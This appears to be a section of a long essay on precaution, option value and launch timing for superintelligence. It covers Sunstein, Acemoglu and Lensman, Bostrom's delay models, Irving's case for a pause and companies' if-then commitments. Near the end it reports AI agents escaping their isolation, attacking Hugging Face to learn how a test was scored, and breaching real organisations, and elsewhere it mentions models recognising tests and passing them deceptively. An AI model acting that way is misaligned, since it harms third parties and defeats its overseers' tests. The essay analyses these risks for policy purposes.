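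The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein accepts weak forms of the precautionary principle but thinks strong ones are incoherent. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), he argues that strong forms forbid every choice, including doing nothing, because each carries risks. A regulator who keeps a drug off the market protects patients from its side effects but leaves them with the disease. People think the principle can guide them, he argues, only because they notice some dangers and overlook others. New technologies frighten people more than familiar problems do, and losses trouble them more than missed gains of the same size.

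Sunstein's objection applies well to superintelligence, which might cause a catastrophe but might also prevent one, such as an engineered pandemic. If developers must prove that building it is safe, it is fair to ask whether those who want a ban must prove that going without it is safe.

Philosophers have replied by limiting the principle. Stephen Gardiner would apply a strong form of it only when people have no reliable probabilities, care relatively little about gains beyond what they can already be sure of, and face an unacceptable worst outcome that they could avoid. Then he would choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. This avoids the paralysis Sunstein described, but people who hope that AI will end poverty or disease care a lot about the gains, so they would say that superintelligence does not meet Gardiner's conditions.

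The worked example shows another difficulty with Gardiner's rule. Without a rival, the worst outcome is −300 if people build now, −10 if they wait, and 0 if they never build. Under the rule, people would never build, even though waiting would lose them at most 10 and let them find out whether the system was safe. With a reckless rival, all three choices could end in disaster, so the rule cannot distinguish a 20% risk from a 40% risk, which is the comparison the developers need to make.

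Daniel Steel, another philosopher, replies to Sunstein that precautions must be consistent, meaning that the standard of evidence used to justify a precaution must not also rule it out. If a speculative story about disaster is enough to justify banning AI, then a speculative story about a disaster that only AI could prevent is enough to reject the ban. Supporters of a ban would need better evidence for the first story than anyone has for the second. Under this rule, neither side can demand proof only from its opponents, though the rule alone doesn't settle which side is right.

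Sunstein has also proposed narrower principles. Under one of them, governments would pay extra to avoid irreversible harm while they learn more. He justifies this with the economics of option value that Arrow, Fisher and Henry began.

### How quickly should people adopt a risky technology?

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) is the most direct attempt to apply these ideas to AI. Both economists are at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Daron Acemoglu had signed the 2023 letter. The paper models an economy with many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses, which the paper calls a disaster. If it does, some of the sectors that have adopted it cannot switch back.

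In their model, a planner acting for the whole of society should adopt the new technology in a given sector when

N − O > μ × λ × η × L

N and O are what the sector would produce this year with the new and old technologies. The probability that a disaster is still to come is μ, and the yearly rate at which it would arrive is λ. The chance that the sector could not switch back is η, and the total future loss from being stuck is L. In words, this year's gain has to be larger than this year's expected loss from getting stuck.

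Society learns about the risk simply from time passing without a disaster. Acemoglu and Lensman start with a 20% chance of disaster, double the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, because they also want to include lesser harms. If a disaster is coming, it takes 20 years to arrive on average. After 20 years without one, the chance that one is still to come has fallen to about 8%, and after 40 years to about 3%.

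If half of the sectors using the technology would be trapped and the yearly damage would be one to five times what a sector produces, adoption should begin very slowly and speed up later. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the technology raises growth from 2% a year to 2.6%, and almost 60 years if it raises growth to 3.8%. By the formula, only about 3% to 5% of sectors should be using the technology after 20 years.

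Surprisingly, a better technology should spread more slowly, but only if the damage from a disaster would exceed what the technology produces. One reason is that a more capable technology does more damage when people misuse it, so the damage grows as quickly as the technology does. The other is that when output is growing almost as fast as people discount the future, a short delay hardly reduces the total benefit. If the harm would be smaller, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner.

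These long delays depend heavily on the assumed growth and discount rates. Acemoglu and Lensman discount the future at 4% a year, and their model works only if growth stays below that rate. When growth is 3.8%, the gap is so small that damage in the distant future counts almost as much as damage today. If a sector's damage is three times its output, becoming trapped at the start would cost about 190 years' worth of output with growth of 2.6%, but 1,050 years' worth with growth of 3.8%. An intelligence explosion like the one MacAskill and Moorhouse describe, with technology improving by 12.5% a year, is outside the model's range unless people discount the future much more steeply.

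The model also makes waiting easier than it would be in practice. In the model, the technology keeps improving at the same rate even if nobody uses it, but real companies might stop investing in products they could not sell. The model also has only one planner and no rival country. Because it is about adopting a technology that already exists, it supports restrictions on using AI more directly than a ban on building it.

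Without a planner, companies would adopt AI too quickly because they would bear only part of the damage. They might also adopt it in the wrong order. For example, AI-generated disinformation could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media companies, which would then be among the first to use it. Taxing AI at the same rate in every sector would slow adoption but not correct the order. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest temporarily banning AI in the sectors where it could do the most harm and allowing it in others.

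Gans accepts much of this reasoning but rejects the assumption that people learn just by waiting. He thinks this "lab learning" suits products such as medicines and building materials, which researchers can test before anyone buys them. Lab learning works less well when the harm depends on how millions of people change their behaviour. In his own model, the chance of discovering a harm depends on how widely people use AI.

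His model has two periods. Suppose that using AI everywhere brings a benefit of 1 in each period, that AI causes damage of 4 in each period if it is harmful, and that the second period counts for 90% as much as the first. For these invented numbers, his assumptions imply the following best levels of use in the first period:

| Chance that AI is harmful | If nobody learns anything | If people learn by using AI and can stop | If people learn by using AI and can't stop |
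|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100% | 100% | 69% |
| 28% | 0% | 100% | 42% |

If the chance that AI proves harmful is 28%, it does more harm than good on average, so nobody should use it unless they can learn from doing so. If they can learn and can also stop, they should try it everywhere, because what they learn is worth the risk of one bad period. If they can't stop, they should still try it in 42% of cases. At a more optimistic 20%, the possibility of being unable to stop is a reason not to use it everywhere.

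Schools show how hard it can be to choose between the two models. Acemoglu and Lensman use them as an example of irreversibility, because it may be impossible to remove chatbots from secondary schools even if they prove to harm learning. Gans uses education to show the limits of testing, because a short trial might find that AI demotivates students but miss the benefits of personal tuition over many years. Both could be true, and schools would then have to use AI to learn its effects, even though they could not easily stop using it.

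Gans's case for learning by use is much weaker for superintelligence. His main concerns are lost jobs, misinformation and cyberattacks, which a society can survive and respond to. In his model people always reach the second period, but nobody learns from a disaster that kills everyone or puts an AI system permanently in charge. People would have to learn about such dangers from something less than full use.

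People can also run a pilot, a limited trial that they can abandon. Tewari (2026), in *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, models a company that can deploy AI fully, run a pilot or wait. A pilot is better than waiting only if what the company learns is worth more than the pilot costs. As in Acemoglu and Lensman's model, rapid progress can be a reason to delay full use, but here the reason is that a system installed today may benefit little from later improvements. Tewari is a venture capital investor, and his model covers only the company's own gains and losses, not harm to anyone else.

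A pilot test of superintelligence would need a system capable enough to reveal the danger but limited enough for people to stop it. A weaker system might be easy to stop because it lacked the abilities that would make a stronger one dangerous, in which case its good behaviour would be poor evidence of how the stronger one would behave.

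## How long should a superintelligence be held back before it is used?

While a superintelligence was being tested, people would go on dying of diseases it might have cured. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) tries to calculate how long a delay would be justified despite such losses. He takes a person-affecting view, counting only people who are alive now. This surprised many readers, because much of his earlier work stresses the future lives that extinction would prevent.

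Other writers have compared building superintelligence to Russian roulette. Bostrom objects that a person who declines to play Russian roulette is safe, whereas everyone alive today will die fairly soon if nothing changes. He instead compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. The patient may benefit from waiting for a better surgeon, but could die while waiting.

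### Launch now or never

Bostrom's simplest model compares only two options, launching a superintelligence immediately and never launching one. He assumes that without superintelligence, people would live another 40 years on average, which is roughly the world's life expectancy at birth (73) minus the age of a typical person (a little over 30).

With it, he assumes that medicine could stop the risk of death from rising with age. In rich countries, a healthy person in their early twenties has about a 0.07% chance of dying each year. Someone who kept that risk forever would live for another 1/0.0007 years on average, or roughly 1,400. If x is the probability that the launch immediately kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

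(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true if x is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

The limit is much lower if superintelligence does less for medicine. If it adds only 20 years, people can expect to live 60 more years after a successful launch, and (1 − x) × 60 is more than 40 only if x is below about 33%. If those 60 years are also twice as good as life today, the limit rises to 67%.

Bostrom has told critics that his 97% figure means only that launching a superintelligence would raise life expectancy at any lower risk of extinction, not that a 97% risk would be acceptable. He adds that a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone, so on his assumptions people could tolerate an even higher chance of misalignment.

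### Waiting for safety research

The choice is harder if safety research can reduce the risk while people wait. In a simplified version of Bostrom's model, let m be a person's chance of dying each year, p the risk that a launch today would kill everyone, and k the yearly rate at which research reduces that risk. This version assumes that life after a successful launch is so long that only reaching it matters.

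Waiting for a year then has a cost of about m × (1 − p), the chance that someone dies that year who would have survived a launch. The benefit is about k × p, the amount by which the risk falls. Waiting is worthwhile as long as the benefit is larger, so people should launch when the risk has fallen to

m/(m + k)

An average of 40 remaining years means that m is 2.5%. If the risk starts at 50%, the simplified model gives these results:

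| Rate at which the risk falls (k) | Launch when the risk reaches | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| 3% a year | 45% | 3 years |
| 10% a year | 20% | 9 years |
| 100% a year | 2.4% | 3 years |

The rates are continuous, so a k of 100% means that the risk falls by 63% over a year. Very slow and very fast progress both favour an early launch. When progress is slow, people die faster than research can improve their chances, and when it is fast, research soon removes most of the danger. One of the two three-year delays therefore ends with a 45% risk of killing everyone, and the other with a 2.4% risk.

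The simplified model leaves out the ordinary years people live while they wait. Bostrom's full formula includes them, which lowers the launch threshold slightly and lengthens the three delays to about 4.1, 9.5 and 3.0 years. Long delays are best only when the risk starts very high and falls slowly. For example, people should wait 58 years if the risk starts at 99% and falls by 0.1% a year, and should never launch if it stays at 99%.

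### Impatience, better lives and caution

Bostrom then adds more realistic preferences. Because many people care less about benefits that are further away, he tries discounting each future year by 3%. He also supposes that life after a launch would be twice as good as life now. Finally, he allows for risk aversion, because few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or killed them at once. The table shows the best delays in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* when the risk starts at 50%. Each row includes the assumptions of the rows above it.

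| Assumptions | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer life only | No delay | 9.4 years | 1.7 years |
| Discounting at 3% | 29.1 years | 11.3 years | 1.7 years |
| Life twice as good | No delay | 6.7 years | 1.5 years |
| Risk aversion | 4.4 years | 8.4 years | 1.6 years |

Discounting makes a large difference because most of the 1,400 years are far away. At 3%, they are worth only about 33 years today, compared with 18 for the ordinary 40. If the choice is between launching now and never launching, the highest acceptable risk falls from 97% to about 44%. It rises to 72% if life afterwards is twice as good, but adding risk aversion lowers that to 61%. If life afterwards is good enough, discounting instead favours an earlier launch, because impatient people want the better life sooner.

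Making life after the launch a thousand times better would not justify launching regardless of the risk. A better future also means a bigger loss if the launch fails, so people would still wait if research were reducing the risk quickly enough.

Bostrom concludes that even with these refinements, the best delay is still usually modest. This is true if safety research makes rapid progress. If the risk falls by only 1% a year, the best delay in the table ranges from zero to 29 years. His conclusions depend heavily on the size of the risk and how fast research is reducing it, and nobody knows how to measure either.

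Even the best delay can leave a high risk. On the assumptions in the last row, people would launch with a 48% risk of killing everyone if the risk fell by 1% a year, 21% if it fell by 10%, and 1.3% if it fell by 90%.

### A fast approach and a short pause

So far, the model assumes that research progresses at a constant rate and that a superintelligence is ready to launch at any time. In reality, researchers have to work on weaker systems until a superintelligence exists. Bostrom expects their progress to speed up once they can study it, test it under controlled conditions and get its help with safety work, and then to slow down again after they have solved the easier problems.

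In his scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years after the system exists, then 25% a year for one year. It then falls by 5% or 10% a year for five years, and by 2% a year after that. The first 1.3 years would cut the risk almost in half. At 5% a year, the next five years would cut the remaining risk by less than a quarter.

It is therefore best to pause soon after the system is ready, but usually not for long. Suppose the system will be ready in five years, the risk of launching it today would be 50%, and research reduces this risk by 5% a year until then. The best pause is 1.3 years. If the risk today were 95%, the best pause would be five years. The longest pause in any of Bostrom's eight scenarios is 6.3 years.

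Pauses of 0.3, 1.3 and 6.3 years recur in his results because he assumes that progress slows down at those points, so the figures are less informative than they look. If the period of rapid progress lasted five years instead of a few months, the best pause could be much longer. The length of that period is a guess, because no one has yet had a superintelligence to study.

Bostrom also considers what happens if people can build the system sooner, and summarises his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In the example with a 50% risk, it would be best to skip all five years of slow progress, then pause for 1.3 years.

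The advice is dangerous if developers hurry but then fail to pause. In the same example, they would launch with a 50% risk, compared with 26% if they hurried and then paused, and 39% if they did neither. Companies already have commercial reasons to hurry, and they would have to pause when they had the most to gain from launching. The calculation also assumes that haste makes the system more dangerous only by leaving less time for research.

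### Tests instead of a fixed date

A pause also gives people time to find out how dangerous the system is. To model this, Bostrom supposes that the risk when the system is first ready could be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%, all equally likely. Each time research reduces the risk by another fifth, developers run a test, which the system fails with a probability equal to its current risk, so a system with an 80% risk has an 80% chance of failing.

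The average risk is 40% just before the first test. It falls to 24% if the system passes and rises to 64% if it fails. One pass is therefore weak evidence of safety, but several passes in a row are much stronger evidence.

With tests, the best plan is to launch soon if the system keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing, rather than to fix a date in advance. In one of Bostrom's scenarios, testing shortens the average delay from 6.3 years to 4.2 but slightly raises the average risk at launch. In another, it lengthens the delay from 1.5 years to 3.0 and cuts the risk from 15% to 11.5%. Even with tests, the average risk at launch ranges from 4% to 21% across the scenarios. Bostrom assumes that a dangerous system cannot deliberately pass a test, but a misaligned superintelligence might be able to.

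### Who would rather wait

The best launch date depends on how long a person expects to live. Under the simplified rule, with a risk that starts at 50% and falls at a rate of 10% a year, someone who expects to live another ten years should want to launch at once, because m is 10% and the threshold is therefore 50%. Someone who expects to live another 60 years should want to wait about twelve and a half years, until the risk is 14%.

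People who are poor or unhappy also have less to lose from a failed launch and more to gain from a successful one. Bostrom therefore argues that prioritarians, who give extra weight to the interests of the worst off, should favour an earlier launch than his main results suggest.

Bostrom considers the opposite view, that a person who reaches about seventy has had a full life and gains little from more. Accepting this view would favour the young and lengthen the delay. He thinks people who hold it confuse old age with the illness and loneliness that often come with it. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

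### When a pause does harm

Bostrom assumes in his models that one decision-maker can freely choose the launch date. He warns that real attempts to delay AI could backfire, and does not endorse any particular policy.

If a pause comes too early, people may conclude that it was pointless and refuse to pause later, when it would help more. AI development might also move to less careful companies or countries, or into military programmes with less public oversight if governments exempt national security. Chips and algorithms could keep improving during the pause, and AI could then advance very suddenly once it ended, before society had learned to live with weaker systems.

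An effective pause has its own dangers. A worldwide ban would need powerful enforcement, which could develop into a permanent system of control. A temporary pause could also become permanent without anyone planning it. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water. If the people in charge are always fairly young and healthy, each new group of them may prefer to wait a few more decades.

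Bostrom thinks the safest pause is one in which the leading developer uses up its lead. This needs no new regulator, and it ends when a rival catches up. But he estimates that the current lead is only a few months, which might cover the first 0.3 years of very rapid safety progress but probably not the useful year after it. For a longer pause, the leading countries would need an agreement. He suggests that the United States and China could suspend large training runs for a fixed period, perhaps with inspectors checking that their biggest data centres were idle.

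He doesn't estimate how likely any of these harms are, and some could also result from the short, late pause he prefers. If one developer pauses just before launching a superintelligence, a less careful rival has a very strong reason to continue.

### Leaving out future generations

The most common objection to the paper is that it leaves out people who have not been born. A launch that killed everyone would also prevent all later generations from existing, but the model counts only the years that present people would lose.

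Including future generations can make the best delay much longer. The simplified rule also works for humanity as a whole if m is the yearly chance that humanity dies out from some other cause. Suppose this chance is 0.1% and the risk from AI falls at a rate of 10% a year. The launch threshold is then about 1%, compared with 20% for people alive today. If the risk starts at 50%, the best delay is 39 years instead of nine.

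Even slight concern for future generations can justify a longer wait. With a starting risk of 50% that falls by 10% a year, the best time to launch under Bostrom's full formula is after 9.4 years, when the risk is 19%. If people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations, they could wait almost 20 years and launch at a risk of about 6%. Their life expectancy would still be more than 800 years.

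Bostrom himself made the case for future generations in his 2003 paper "Astronomical Waste". He argued that a spacefaring civilisation could support so many people that every year of delay in reaching it would waste an enormous number of possible lives. But extinction would waste all of them, so someone who cares about possible people should put safety before speed. Even a very long delay can be worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction. If civilisation could flourish for a billion years, a thousand-year delay would lose only a millionth of that time. *why i reject the longtermist argument against accelerating*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls the 2003 paper the intellectual foundation of the view that AI differs from other policy questions because it threatens human existence.

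The two papers reach different conclusions mainly because they count different people. Bostrom has told critics that he would not call the person-affecting view correct, or endorse it all things considered. He thinks it may be one part of a more complicated moral view, and that it is useful to work out what each part implies. Futurism's *Man Behind Simulation Hypothesis Warns That Extinction of Humanity Is a Risk* reports that when a Wired journalist raised the objection, Bostrom said that extinction has concerned him a great deal, but that this paper is about what would be best for people alive now.

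In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström rejects this defence. He complains that Bostrom's paper encourages people to rush towards superintelligence while letting Bostrom deny that he recommended it. He thinks Bostrom is responsible for choosing to publish this analysis before the one that includes future generations. Bostrom concedes that people may well quote the paper as support for more than it shows.

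His defence describes the paper fairly, since the paper states its limits clearly. It is less convincing for the conclusion, where he calls surgery "the appropriate analogy" for developing superintelligence without repeating that this applies only to people alive today. Unlike a patient's death in surgery, human extinction would also prevent future generations from existing.

### What people want, and whether they agreed

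Häggström also objects that most people want more than a long and pleasant life for themselves. He expects that most, if asked, would refuse to accept even a 1% risk of an AI catastrophe for a chance to live to 1,000. Other critics point out that people want their children to outlive them, or want the world to continue.

Bostrom replies that some of these wishes cancel out. A grandmother might accept a later launch for the sake of her grandchildren, who have time to wait, but they might accept an earlier one for her sake. This applies to relatives who are alive now, but not to a wish for humanity to survive, which only favours caution.

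It is unclear how strong that wish is. Bostrom notes that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on distant generations. Some of his defenders cite a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which people did not find human extinction uniquely bad when asked in the simplest way. But a person can care less about future people than present ones and still refuse to gamble with everyone's future. The calculation with a tenth of life expectancy suggests that even fairly weak concern would delay a launch considerably.

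Consent is a separate problem. A heart patient decides whether to have the operation, but a company that launched a superintelligence would be risking the lives of billions of people who had not agreed to it. Häggström accepts that requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban, but thinks developers should at least have the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population. He criticises Bostrom for not mentioning consent. In reply to a similar criticism, Bostrom said that people can study the effects of a choice without settling who should make it. That is reasonable, but it means his model can't show that anyone would be entitled to launch.

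Another critic pointed out that in the simplest model, a 97% chance that everyone dies is equivalent to the certain death of 97% of people. Most people would be horrified by a plan to kill 97% of humanity so that the rest could live for 1,400 years. Yet that plan would leave survivors who could have children, while the gamble would probably leave nobody. Bostrom answers that deliberately killing people may be morally different from letting technology advance, even if the expected results are the same. He adds that the plan would treat people much more unequally. Both answers rely on moral considerations that the model leaves out, which supports the critic's view that life expectancy is a poor guide by itself.

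### Would the benefits arrive?

Bostrom repeated his estimate on a podcast in November 2026, giving a range of 1,200 to 1,400 years and calling it perhaps "a quite conservative lower bound". It is conservative in that superintelligence might also prevent accidents and infections. But IBTimes UK's *Former Oxford Philosopher Nick Bostrom Says AI Superintelligence Could Extend Human Lifespans* points out that neither the paper nor the interview offers clinical evidence that people could live so long. The figure follows from assuming that ageing no longer makes people more likely to die, and is not evidence that anyone could achieve this or that everyone would receive the treatment.

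In the simplest model, doubts about the benefits matter surprisingly little. Suppose there is only a 10% chance that a safe superintelligence would extend people's remaining life expectancy to 1,400 years, and that otherwise it would stay at 40. The average is 176 years, so launching still raises life expectancy if the risk of catastrophe is below 77%. But if people also discount the future at 3%, the limit falls to about 7%. Bostrom's case is much weaker with both changes than with either alone.

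A medical breakthrough might also slow ageing without superintelligence. Bostrom accepts that this would make longer delays worthwhile, because fewer people would die while they waited. If death rates fell to the level he expects from superintelligence, the best pause would lengthen from 1.3 years to 6.3 in the scenario where the system is ready in five years, the risk today is 50% and people discount at 3%. If the risk today were 95%, the best pause would lengthen from five years to almost 14. He does not estimate how likely such a breakthrough is. He thinks that AI just short of superintelligence is more likely to raise death rates at first, for example through new biological weapons or war, than to lower them.

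The models also leave out most kinds of irreversible change other than death. They assume that anyone who survives a launch will have a life worth living. A permanent dictatorship that kept its subjects healthy for 1,400 years would therefore count as a success, though the models could assign those years a lower quality. If superintelligence could trap people in lives worse than death, the highest acceptable risk would be lower than any of Bostrom's figures.

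### Jones on growth and extinction

The economist Charles Jones studied a similar gamble in a 2024 paper, *The A.I. Dilemma: Growth versus Existential Risk*, in which AI makes people richer but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. A planner decides how many years to keep using it. In Bostrom's summary, the best number of years depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer.

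A simplified version shows why. Suppose AI raises consumption by 10% a year and has a 1% chance of killing everyone each year. Let v be the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Using AI for another year brings a gain of 10% of a year's consumption and an expected loss of 1% of v, so the planner should stop when v reaches 10. Suppose v starts at 6. It will rise as people get richer, because each extra dollar matters less to them while their lives are worth more.

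How fast v rises depends on how quickly extra consumption loses value. If the value of consumption grows with its logarithm, a standard assumption in economics, v takes 40 years to reach 10. By then, people are about 55 times richer, but the total risk of extinction has reached 33%. If extra consumption loses value faster (a relative risk aversion of 2 instead of 1), v reaches 10 after four and a half years. People then stop when they are 57% richer, and the total risk of extinction is about 4%.

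The planner in Jones's model accepts much more risk from AI if it lowers death rates as well as raising incomes. People who are already rich gain little from more money but a lot from living longer. Someone who expects AI mainly to raise incomes therefore has much less reason to accept the risk than someone who expects it to cure ageing.

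## Will the evidence arrive in time to act on it?

Nobody can yet measure the risks that Bostrom's launch dates depend on. Waiting for better evidence before doing anything expensive makes sense only if that evidence comes while people can still change course.

### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British academic David Collingridge argued that people can easily change a major technology while it is new, but don't yet know what harm it will do. Once they know, so much depends on it that changing it is slow and expensive. He recalled that an early British royal commission thought the worst problem with cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads. By the time people understood what cars did to air and cities, millions already drove to work.

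Collingridge advised people to prefer technologies whose faults they could discover quickly and correct cheaply, rather than rely on better forecasting, which he did not think would solve this problem. His advice is useful for a chatbot, which a company can withdraw. But a superintelligence might be able to stop people from correcting it, in which case his advice is only a reason not to build one.

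*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), to which more than 100 experts contributed, describes a similar "evidence dilemma" for governments. Acting too early may entrench rules that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm. The report makes no policy recommendations. The previous edition, *International AI Safety Report* (2025), warned that after a sudden leap in AI's abilities, reducing the harm might even be impossible.

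Collingridge expected people to understand a technology better as it spread. Bengio and colleagues give reasons why this may happen slowly with AI. The best models improve from month to month, but major laws usually take years. Companies often don't disclose safety problems they find during development, and they have more capable models in-house than the public can use. Outsiders can rarely repeat the work, because training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

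Tests can also miss the harm. In one study that Bengio and colleagues cite, language models trained to sound warmer became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, yet scored about as well as before on standard tests. Models have also become better at telling a test from real use, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed until after release.

### Irving's case for acting now

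Geoffrey Irving was chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, and previously worked at OpenAI and DeepMind. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, published in TIME on 3 October, Irving (2026) puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI will kill everyone at about 50%. He thinks that people's actions over the next two to ten years will determine the outcome, and that AI development should pause now.

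Irving uses his figure, which he does not claim is precise, to argue that experts still disagree about basic questions. He does not expect them to agree until it is too late to change course. *Media Monitor* (2026), a news summary of the essay, lists four skills that he thinks would be enough for an AI system to kill everyone: hacking, persuasion, hiding its thoughts from people, and planning with other AI agents. He says companies deliberately train for abilities very close to these.

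He has explained elsewhere why the disagreement may last. People can usually judge and correct a model's work while the model is less capable than they are. Once models surpass their supervisors, they will increasingly provide the feedback that trains their successors. Experiments on weaker models may not show whether that will go well, so the most important evidence would come from systems that nobody has built.

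Irving's argument is more convincing than his probability estimate. Being unsure about several questions does not by itself make the chance of disaster 50%. If three independent questions each have an even chance of a bad answer, the probability of disaster is 12.5% when it requires all three bad answers and 87.5% when any one is enough. Most people would still want to act on a 12.5% chance of extinction, so Irving does not need the 50% figure.

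His argument does depend on the important disagreements staying open, and some of them have already narrowed. A decade ago, people could only speculate about whether an AI system would behave differently when it recognised a test. Researchers have since observed this, but they still don't know whether a superintelligence would do it well enough to fool everyone.

One can also accept that governments can't wait for certainty without agreeing that they should pause AI. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) recommends "adaptive governance", in which institutions act on the best evidence they have, say what they are unsure of, watch the results and revise their rules. This works for mistakes that leave time to revise the rules, but Irving doubts people will have that time.

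### The case for evidence first

Many politicians and researchers want strong evidence before governments pass demanding rules. When California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed the AI safety bill SB 1047 in 2024, he said that regulation must rest on empirical evidence and science. Rishi Bommasani and sixteen other researchers argue that governments should commit heavily to a policy only if evidence of the risk meets a high standard. Narayanan and Kapoor say in their book *AI Snake Oil* that estimates of the probability of a catastrophe from AGI are not meaningful, because there are no past cases to check them against. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) collects these views to criticise how people use them.

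Rules made early may target the wrong thing, as the royal commission's might have if it had regulated dust. Some AI rules apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. Developers have since found that they can also improve a model by letting it use more computing power when it answers, and these rules do not count that additional power.

Early rules can also protect the companies that are already ahead. If safety tests cost $20 million a year, a company with annual revenue of $20 billion spends 0.1% of that on them, but a start-up with revenue of $10 million can't afford them. The large company may even welcome the rules, and it has a reason to defend them if they turn out to be useless.

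If society pauses AI development, it might also permanently lose the benefits of superintelligence. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, a post on the forum LessWrong, wolajacy (2026) argues that AI progress depends on better chips and rising investment. According to the post, investors are easily frightened, so a pause would probably cause an "AI winter", a long period in which money leaves the field. wolajacy considers never developing superintelligence worse than a moderate risk of extinction.

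If this is right, a pause would be harder to reverse than its supporters think. But even according to the post, chips would keep improving in the long run, making superintelligence cheaper to build and easier to fund, and earlier AI winters did end. The argument shows that a pause could last longer than anyone intended, but not that it would last forever.

### When demanding proof means doing nothing

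Casper and colleagues object to treating a lack of evidence as a reason to do nothing, which they say industries have often encouraged. In 1965, a cancer doctor told the US Congress to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". In 1990, the physicist Fred Singer wrote that climate science was too uncertain to justify drastic action. Casper and colleagues print both passages beside a 2024 letter against SB 1047 and invite readers to guess which is which.

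The comparison is a good reason to ask who benefits from delay, but it does not show that the 2024 letter was wrong. People who say the evidence is weak may be stalling, or they may be right. By 1965 there were already many studies of smokers with lung cancer, but there are no studies of superintelligences.

A history without disasters is also weak evidence of safety. Casper and colleagues point out that the space shuttle Challenger flew successfully nine times before it broke apart in 1986. If every flight had a 10% chance of disaster, the chance of nine successes would still be 0.9^9, or about 39%. NASA could investigate the accident and redesign the shuttle, but nobody could do the same after human extinction.

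Some evidence is missing because the people who have it don't publish it. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some users, and Casper and colleagues complain that the company never published a report explaining why. Companies also have a legal reason not to write down dangers, since an engineer's email about one can be used against them in court.

Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do, from process regulation, which governs how they do it. In food regulation, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, and a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. They accept that a lack of evidence can be a reason to postpone a ban, but it is also a reason to introduce process rules quickly, because those rules produce the missing evidence. Governments could require developers to register their most powerful models, report serious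 incidents, protect whistleblowers and let outsiders assess the risks. If such a rule proves unnecessary, the harm is limited to extra paperwork for some companies.

Reporting rules answer much of the case for evidence first, since they cost little money and commit governments to little. They only partly answer Irving, because they help everyone else learn sooner about a danger a company has found but don't help with dangers that no company has discovered.

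### Deciding in advance what would count as a warning

Companies have tried to avoid the dilemma by deciding beforehand which evidence would make them act. Bengio and colleagues call these "if-then" commitments. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks, which describe how they plan to manage the risks of more capable models.

A full commitment of this type has four steps:

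1. The company sets a threshold, which is an ability that would make a model dangerous, such as helping an untrained person to make a biological weapon.
2. It tests its models during development and before release to see whether they have the ability or are close to it.
3. If they are, it introduces safeguards that it chose in advance, such as better protection against theft or access only for approved customers.
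4. If the safeguards are not ready, it pauses training or release until they are.

People who want evidence first can accept this, because nobody has to pay for strong safeguards until a test shows a need for them. People who fear delay can accept it too, because the argument about what to do happens before the emergency.

The test has to raise the alarm early, since safeguards take time to build. If they take T months and the ability doubles every D months, the company must start building them when the ability has reached this fraction of the dangerous level:

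1 / 2^(T/D)

Suppose the safeguards take a year. If the ability doubles every seven months, METR's older estimate for the length of tasks AI can complete, the company has to start work on them when the ability is at about 30% of the dangerous level. If it doubles every 89 days, METR's later estimate, the company has to start at about 6%. These figures are only illustrations, because task length is not a measure of danger, but they show that when progress is fast, a company has to act on results that look harmless.

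A threshold also covers only the dangers that somebody thought of. In late 2026, American security agencies and eight technology companies called for a rapid move to new forms of encryption after advances in code-breaking. Mowshowitz (2026), in the weekly newsletter *AI #197*, took this as a sign that AI will gain abilities nobody had anticipated. He had not yet studied the case in detail, but the general point is sound. If a company tests only for biological weapons, its tests will not reveal other dangers.

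### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of its AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks by themselves), some of them attacked a real company, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI did not realise until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its technical report on the incident (August 2026).

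METR published an independent investigation on 26 August. It found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. It also found that about 700 of them had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test's scoring worked.

Earlier signs had not prevented it. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026), an anniversary post about the book of that name, says that agents began to escape their limits inside OpenAI in May and were very active online by June. The post, which favours halting AI development, also complains that the public learned only in August how much worse the events were than OpenAI's first announcements had implied. Anthropic was slow to find similar problems. On 30 July it disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations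 during badly configured tests dating back to April, Anadolu Agency reported.

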